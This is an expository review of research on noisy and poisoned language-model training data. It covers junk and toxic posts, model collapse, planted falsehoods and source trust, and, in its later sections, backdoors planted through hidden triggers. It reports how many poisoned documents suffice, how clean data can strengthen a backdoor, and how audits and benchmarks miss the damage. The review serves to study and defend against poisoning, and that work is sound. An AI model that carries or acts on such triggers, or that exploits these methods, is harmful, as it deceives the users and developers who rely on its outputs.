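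A third group tried to make models less sensitive to noise by adding a training stage before pretraining. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a billion-parameter model on 65 million tokens produced by 1,000 small networks with random parameters. These sequences look like noise but contain patterns that a model can learn. They then trained the model on web text in which up to 15% of the sequences were random. It needed up to 49% less web text to reach the same final loss as a model that skipped the first stage.

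Noise also did more harm in their measurements than in the GPT-2 experiments. Without the extra stage, 15% noise raised the billion-parameter model's perplexity from 114 to 160 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This is probably partly because the random sequences replaced clean ones, which left the model less real text to learn from, and partly because training covered only about 1.6 billion tokens, compared with nearly 200 billion for GPT-2. The extra stage lowered perplexity from 160 to 94 at 15% noise, but it also lowered it from 114 to 77 with no added noise. Much of the benefit therefore comes from a better start to training in general, and only part from resistance to noise.

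Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention. During noisy training, ordinary models increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens, which is useless. Models that had gone through the extra stage did this even more at first, but soon did it less.

### Short, popular posts

Unlike gibberish, posts written to attract attention have a lot in common. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied the effects of training finished chatbots further on such posts. They started from a million public posts on Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, a post was junk if it was shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no such engagement. Under the second, a language model sorted posts by content and marked clickbait, exaggerated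 claims and conspiracy theories as junk. Its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time.

They trained four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or comparison posts, then briefly fine-tuned them on instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition. Accuracy on the science questions is for answers with written-out reasoning.

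| Test | Original model | Comparison posts | 20% junk | 50% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard school science questions, % correct | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts, score | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

Even the comparison posts made the model worse, so junk can account for only the difference between the second column of results and those to its right. There is hardly any difference at a junk share of 20%. The second definition of junk produced smaller effects, and mixing in 20% good posts was enough to restore the scores on reasoning and long texts. Personality questionnaires gave erratic results. For example, the model's psychopathy score was lower with 50% junk than with none, but much higher with 100%.

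After junk training, 84% of the model's wrong answers to the science questions came from answering without working through the problem first. This would be expected after training on very short texts, but length isn't the whole explanation. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, accuracy was 10 points lower with junk than with comparison posts. When they selected by popularity alone, it was nearly 17 points lower. They don't know exactly which feature of popular posts causes this.

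Later training on cleaner data only partly repaired the damage. Xing and colleagues tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. At best, this narrowed the gap with the original model from 20 points to 17 on the science questions and from 23 to 9 on long texts. These are tiny amounts of training by a developer's standards, so the experiment doesn't show that the damage is permanent. Few developers would train a model only on viral posts, and Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter/X and the models they tested.

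### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Developers often filter insults and hate speech out of pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but also slightly worse at recognising it. Removing the most toxic 9% of one large collection lowered the score for generating toxic text by 18% and the score for identifying it by 1%.

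Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They pretrained a series of models, each with about a billion parameters, on some 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so any difference between the models came from the added posts.

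As expected, the models became more toxic. With 10% 4chan text, their average toxicity on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But they also responded better to later correction. One method, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it while the model writes. Weak steering reduced toxicity to 36 in the model trained on clean text and to 16 in the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Preference tuning reduced the scores to 39 and 27 respectively. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same, at 39 and 38.

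Li and colleagues argue that a model which rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity with much the same internal activity as unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those ideas, and that more examples let the model represent it more separately. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the internal activity of models trained on 4chan text. The benefit for steering was greatest when 4chan text made up around 10% of the training data and smaller above that, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

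The two studies of bad posts are compatible. Xing and colleagues trained finished models on junk alone, then tried general-purpose repairs. Li and colleagues mixed toxic posts into a much larger amount of clean text from the start, then applied a correction aimed specifically at toxicity. That correction requires labelling what is wrong. Developers can identify insults by their wording, but false claims in neutral prose are much harder to identify.

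### Machine-written text and model collapse

Language models now write much of the text on the web, and later crawls collect it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied the extreme case in which each new model trains on the previous model's output. In this process, known as model collapse, the models gradually lose rare content and eventually produce repetitive or meaningless text.

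The first losses can happen even if no model makes a mistake. Suppose that 2 out of 100 texts about camels mention the wild Bactrian camel, and that a model learns this proportion exactly. It then writes 100 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. Each text has a 2% chance of mentioning the species, so the chance that none of them does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If that happens, no later model can learn about it. If just one text mentions it, the next model learns a share of 1%, and the chance of losing the species in the following round rises to 37%. The share can also go up by luck, but the chance that the species has disappeared after ten rounds is roughly 70%.

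Real models add further errors, because they can't represent their training text perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new generation on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in every round.

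Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text on the web is usually added to the old text instead of replacing it. In the camel example, the 100 original texts would stay in the training set, so the wild camel could not vanish from it, and random errors in its share would stay small. New texts make up half of the data after the first round, a third after the second and a quarter after the third. If a full replacement adds up to one unit of variance, the usual measure of random error, these rounds add at most ¼, ⅑ and 1/16 of a unit. The total stays below 0.65 units, however many rounds follow. With replacement, each of the first few rounds adds almost a full unit.

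Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the new data are added to the old. They find a similar pattern in experiments with small language models and image generators.

Accumulation works well against random errors but less well against a consistent bias. Suppose that 60% of forum posts say camels store water in their humps and 40% say they store fat. A chatbot that always gives the likelier answer will write "water" every time. If each round adds as many chatbot posts as there were original posts, the share for "fat" drops to 20% after one round and 13% after two. The original posts remain, but they make up a shrinking share of the data. Developers can slow this down by filtering out machine-written text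 or giving more weight to older sources.

Scattered wrong labels and most gibberish mainly increase the amount of data and computing needed for training, as long as enough correct examples remain and training stays stable. Sampling errors in machine-written text average out when the text is added to a growing collection, but build up when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Popular misconceptions and shared tendencies, such as answering too briefly, don't average out in either case.

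## Experiments with false statements in training text

Language models often answer correctly on subjects where the web is full of mistakes. This may be for the same reason that the digit classifiers coped with random labels: people who are wrong tend to make different mistakes, so no single mistake is as common as the truth. To test whether models also prefer true statements for other reasons, researchers have trained them on text that contains known falsehoods.

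### Scattered errors and errors that follow a rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so the models could not learn to favor correct solutions from frequency alone. In one version of the training text the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

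The usual test compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the probability it gives to one wrong answer. This makes the model look better than it is. Suppose the problem is 7 × 8, and the model has learned that half of the solutions give 56, but not which wrong answer the other half give. It gives 56 a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers, at 5% each. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any one wrong answer, although the model has only reproduced the proportions in its training text.

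Krestnikov's measure weighs the correct answer against every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + *P*(wrong₁) + *P*(wrong₂) + …]

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% however many wrong answers there are, so a score above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer.

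| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct answer | Random errors: share of the correct answer | One false rule: share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only solutions of equal length, because shorter ones automatically get more probability.

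With random errors, the largest model preferred correct answers, but its share was only 9 points above 50%, while its pairwise score was 37 points above. Small models give a lot of probability to answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred wrong answers. On a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% after training on text with no errors, compared with 99.7% for the largest model. In a second collection of problems, a model with 12 million parameters already preferred correct answers.

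With a single false rule, the models showed no preference at any size. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also showed none, with shares between 49% and 51%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors. Krestnikov also replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, for example turning every "France" into "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs with the originals. The models didn't favour the originals.

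Models prefer a consistent falsehood to the truth once the falsehood is more common in the training text. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Random errors had much less effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

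A third kind of error lies between the two. Krestnikov added one of ten fixed offsets to each correct product, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model can learn this rule. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the correct answer's share of the probability fell to between 43% and 45%, but the rule's answer didn't overtake it. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer got roughly 43%, the rule's answer 24% and all the other wrong answers 33%. Learning the false rule may simply have made the model less confident in its arithmetic, but the saved results aren't enough to tell whether it did.

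The title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov now treats only as motivation. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. A rule takes little space to store, while random errors have to be stored one by one, so training might favour the truth over random errors but not over a compact false system. Two experiments seemed to support this until Krestnikov applied the new measure. For example, adding a second false rule raised the correct answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at 48%. The models also favoured the correct answer (55.6% at the largest size) over one simple false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Nobody knows which properties of a false rule determine whether models favour the correct answer over it.

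### How context helps a model tell true from false

Krestnikov's problems gave no clue about which solution was correct, but the text surrounding a claim on the web often provides one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the earth is flat, so a model can predict the page better if it keeps track of whether earlier claims were true.

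They looked for this pattern in 2,913 annotated news articles. Annotators had labelled about 2% of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels concern whether an event happened, so this is only indirect evidence about mistaken or dishonest authors.

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every example contains two statements, such as the capital of a country and the nationality of a politician. Either both statements are true or both have random endings. If half of the examples are true, a model that ignores the first statement should give the correct ending of the second a probability of about 50%. A model that checks the first statement can be almost certain of the correct ending after a true one and spread its probability widely after a false one. Checking the first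 statement therefore reduces the average loss by one bit per prediction, the largest reduction possible. When 99% of the examples are true, as in their main experiments, the reduction is only 0.08 bits.

The models learned to use even this small advantage, but slowly. A single-layer model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 training batches. At that stage it confidently predicted the correct ending even after a false statement. A simple classifier could distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident about the second ending after a false first statement.

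"True" here means only that a statement has the ending that most often follows its subject in the training data. If most of the web said that camels store water in their humps, a model that learned this way would presumably treat "fat" as the false answer, and might treat a page that correctly said "fat" as unreliable.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a finished model, Llama 3 8B. When two false sentences preceded a factual one, the probability of the correct ending was about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with truth raised that probability. These results fit their hypothesis, but they don't prove that Llama learned to distinguish true from false statements the way the small models did.

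### Learning which sources to believe

A model might also learn from experience that some sources are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. Separate statements linked the aliases to names, for example "xyz is Cleopatra". Each began with one of two tags, random strings that represented two sources. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.

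In a second round, they trained the model only on statements about new aliases, all of them correct whichever tag they carried. The model still answered questions about a new alias better if the statement about it had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly whom an alias referred to. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

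When the tags predicted reliability 95% of the time in the first round, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than correct statements with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead models in a similar way, because these ideas seem to confirm one another.

The model answered direct questions about aliases better when they had a third tag it had never seen than when they had the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. On this test, the model seems to have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. Training on all the statements together instead of in two rounds removed the anomaly. The experiments used artificial data, so it is unclear how strongly the effect influences what a model learns from, say, Wikipedia and an anonymous forum.

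### Wavering between true and plausible

A claim's plausibility usually matches its truth, so a model can do well on most questions by relying on plausibility. To separate the two, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave each model a list of correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and popular misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that relies on plausibility would label every claim on the original list correctly but get these wrong.

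Wen and colleagues ran this test on copies of the open Olmo 3 and Apertus models saved at different points in pretraining. The models switched repeatedly between the two ways of answering instead of improving steadily. In a similar test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next sum broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved 81% of these sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

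The researchers suggest that superficial and more general ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which one the model uses. They didn't plant any falsehoods, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that switches between the two is easier to poison. But it does mean developers can't assume that a model that does well on questions about misconceptions will still do so after more pretraining.

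### From false answers to wrong decisions

Developers usually look for a planted falsehood by asking the model about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether the answer predicts how the model uses the same fact in another task. They trained eight existing models further on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". These falsehoods need no trigger, unlike a backdoor. For each model, the researchers trained a control on the same text with the true capitals, because further training can itself damage a model and even models trained on accurate text make mistakes.

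The decision task is a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program asks the model seven questions, each naming four of the cities and asking whether the capital is among them. Each city has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the result. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model's answers must match Berlin's pattern on at least three of the four questions where the two patterns differ, or on two if a tie-break favours Berlin.

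The table gives the results after training on 1,000 false statements per country. "Direct" is the percentage of direct questions on which the model gave the false capital a higher score than the true one. The other columns compare the control with the model trained on falsehoods.

| Model | Direct, % | False city chosen in the game, % | True city chosen in the game, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
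| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

When prompted directly, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but in the game they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls. Some of this gap comes from how Tian and Rizoiu measured the answers. The direct test compares the scores of two named cities, so a result of 100% doesn't mean the model would write "Berlin" every time. The game also tolerates some wrong answers. But even when judged on a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false capital's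 side on only 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. Part of the difference is probably because the direct prompts were incomplete sentences much like those in the training text, whereas the game required the model to use the fact in a different form.

An audit that asks direct questions and records only which city scores higher can also miss damage. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet these apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true city to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the second smallest. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards and one or two boards respectively. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead on these facts shrank from a factor of about 100 million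 per token to 1.16.

Falsehoods also caused mistakes that don't look related to them. Gemma chose the true city 26 points less often than its control but the false one only 10 points more often, so most of the extra errors were other cities, and counting only the planted answer will underestimate the harm. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, Madrid may be the closest match to the whole set.

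### When correcting the fact doesn't repair the decision

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair poisoned models. Further training on text that didn't mention the affected countries was no help. In one experiment, the number of prompts answered with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on true statements corrected the models' answers to direct questions. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital on at least 96% of direct questions. But they chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Control models that received the same correction but were never poisoned chose the right city in 88.4% of games. The corrected models rarely chose the planted capital, and their yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

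This result comes from three runs of one model. When the original training text included the true statements alongside the false ones, as web text usually does, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% during correction. In the Llama and Gemma experiments, correction damaged the controls too, so the loss there can't be attributed to the earlier falsehoods. Still, a developer who corrects a false answer should also test tasks that depend on it.

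### False posts about the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over fire-related matters, but only 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

Researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the false posts, mixed with other text so that the passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained control models on corrected posts or on unrelated text, then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included the false claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of the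 15 false claims were in answers to the ten prompts, out of twelve, that didn't mention arson.

Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so an auditor who searched for the original figure would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To find out what the models had learned from, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately in new passages. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 7 of 12 answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but correctly referred to charges led to no claims about arrests, but 5 of 12 answers repeated the wrong number. A fact-checker therefore has to check the claim about the people involved as well as the figure.

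The false number could also affect models' answers after they had mostly stopped repeating it. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had faced charges and compared the replies with thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure. Between an early and a late point in training, models trained on false posts went from answering 183 in 22 of 48 replies to 3. But the cases in which they put the figure on the wrong side of a threshold rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on unrelated text were also wrong in 68 cases, so the false posts caused only part of this error. Models trained on corrected posts were wrong in 48.

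### Medical misinformation and standard benchmarks

The bushfire experiment used a far higher concentration of false text than an attacker could expect to achieve across a large pretraining corpus. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, tested a much lower one. They planted machine-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training collection. In one test, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. The misinformation filled 2,000 articles and made up 0.001% of the tokens. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful content. Tian and Rizoiu note that the clinicians who judged the harm didn't know which model had written each passage.

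Writing enough false articles would not be difficult. Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 within a day. If an attack on a corpus of ten trillion tokens needed the same proportion of false text, it would take about 200,000 articles, though the attacker would also have to get them into the training set.

Common benchmarks for medical language models failed to identify the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with a general benchmark of 14,042 questions. A model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 points below the original model, but only 0.3 points below the control trained on true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the loss came from the extra training, not the falsehoods. Benchmarks like this cover many subjects, so errors about a few facts barely affect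 the total. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers and health systems shouldn't rely on benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety and recommends testing specifically for planted misinformation.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a medical model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the known relationships between them. In a simulation, this check detected 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which would matter if clinicians had to review every warning. The check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. It compares relationships instead of searching for particular words, as an auditor would have needed to do with the bushfire answers. But no comparable database exists for most of what people ask chatbots, and a knowledge graph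 can only catch errors about relationships it covers.

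## Experiments with planted documents and hidden triggers

Experiments with backdoors suggest that large models often aren't harder to poison than small ones. Until 2025, research on poisoned pretraining data usually implied that they were, because it assumed that an attack requires a fixed share of the data. The estimate that an attacker would need about 200,000 false medical articles to poison a corpus of ten trillion tokens depends on the same assumption.

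### Poison as a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned and preference-tuned the models on clean data, as a developer would, and checked which effects of the poison remained.

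Researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change the model's answers for all users, for example by making it say that California is larger than Texas or that one brand of printer is better than another.

Three of the four effects survived. The gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger the models wrote as fluently as clean ones. When given a hand-written extraction request, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. The planted beliefs also persisted, although the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. The attack on refusals failed. The trigger often made those models incoherent,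 but not measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn such a complex behaviour.

The researchers repeated the gibberish attack at lower poison rates, down to 0.0001% of tokens. The attack clearly survived later training at 0.001%, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% meant a million poisoned tokens each time. These runs therefore couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the rate or the number of poisoned tokens.

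### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. They ran each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount with three poison counts and three random seeds, for 72 runs.

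The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. Researchers can measure this right after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors appear reliably only after fine-tuning.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion, so the poison rates were

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

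420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of clean text, with and without the trigger at the end. They calculated the perplexity of each continuation, which is the exponential of the average −log *p* per token, where *p* is the token's probability. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a high perplexity because random words are improbable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

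The last column of the table gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

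The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The trigger affected the largest model more than the smallest, even though the largest had the lowest poison rate. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes nearly disappeared, and all four models ended with a rise of about 355 to 460.

If the attack had needed a fixed 0.0035% of the training data to be poisoned, attacking the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken more than 5,000 documents. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used, it would have taken about 155,000.

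### Separating model size from the amount of clean data

In the main comparison, the larger models also read more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the dilution of the poison. The runs in which the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models read half or twice the usual amount of clean text are therefore a better test of dilution. Within each size, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, although the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

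Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. All of them learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches. In a separate test with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, though it needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates to the model's parameters.

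During fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the language switch with a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about five, though they caution that other curves could fit equally well. The size of each training adjustment mattered much more. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

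The threshold can be much higher for other behaviours and models. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a backdoor in how a 4-billion-parameter model uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data didn't predict whether a run succeeded, and a rule that 250 examples are enough would also have been wrong.

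Evidence also suggests that dilution can reduce memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) reports on a set of models trained to study memorisation, with known passages inserted into their pretraining data. Adding copies of a passage increased memorisation less in models trained on a larger corpus. The final model didn't memorise passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Larger models memorised more.

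These findings don't contradict the backdoor results, because memorising a passage isn't the same as learning to react to a trigger. But they make it less safe to assume that the amount of clean text never matters. The backdoor results may be consistent across model sizes partly because larger models memorise better, which offsets the extra dilution.

### Why a rare trigger needs so few documents

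Souly and colleagues offer as partial explanations that larger models learn from fewer examples and that the model may need a minimum number of adjustments. Neither explains why so much clean text fails to cancel out the poison. A plausible reason is that the clean text contains almost nothing about the trigger, though they didn't test this directly.

Suppose *k* poisoned documents follow a phrase with gibberish, and *c* clean documents follow the same phrase with ordinary text. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data will write gibberish after the phrase with a probability of about

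*k* / (*k* + *c*)

If the phrase never occurs in clean text, *c* is zero and the result is 100%. Adding another 200 billion tokens of clean text doesn't change this, as long as none of it contains the phrase. The formula leaves out how many examples the model needs before it learns the connection at all, which would explain why 100 documents failed.

Changing a common belief is different, because the corpus already contains many correct documents on the subject. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents claiming that camels store water in their humps, and 10,000 clean documents say the humps store fat. The false claim makes up 2.4% of the statements on the subject. In a corpus ten times as large, with 100,000 correct documents, it makes up 0.25%. The attacker would have to add false documents in proportion to the corpus to keep the same influence. This agrees with the experiments on mathematics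 problems, in which models followed a consistent falsehood once it was more common than the truth.

A false claim about a subject that clean text hardly mentions may behave more like a rare trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested planted beliefs only at a poison rate of 0.1%, so their results can't show how the required number of poisoned documents would change with corpus size.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

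*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which clean examples even made a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received a historical American name no longer in use. After training on 600 such examples, a model with 8 billion parameters answered Michael's questions on other subjects in a 19th-century manner only 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users called James and Alice received bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

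Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so the data don't show which one triggers the old-fashioned language. The model mostly links the language to the bird request, so the effect doesn't carry over to other questions. The clean examples contain the same request with ordinary answers, which makes the name the better explanation.

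Clean data that closely matched the poisoned examples had the strongest effect, whereas adding unrelated instructions weakened the transfer. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. In a smaller model, the rate reached only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, even though the total amount of training was the same.

This effect could mislead an audit, because a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious dataset alone may see no harm, then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean examples. Clarke and colleagues showed the effect in fine-tuning, and it may not work the same way in pretraining.

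### What later training removes

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language switch gradually became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they distributed the poison, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. In a fine-tuning experiment with all the poison at the start, further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero.

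Another experiment simulated safety training, with answers in German standing in for harmful answers. New examples taught the models to reply in English even to German questions. With 100 of these examples, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests made the backdoor work on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. Subsequent preference tuning on clean data deactivated the backdoor.

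In these cases, as in Zhang and colleagues' failed attack on refusals, the later training taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically train a model to stop writing gibberish after a phrase that never appears in the fine-tuning data. This may explain why the gibberish backdoor survived, although nobody has isolated the cause.

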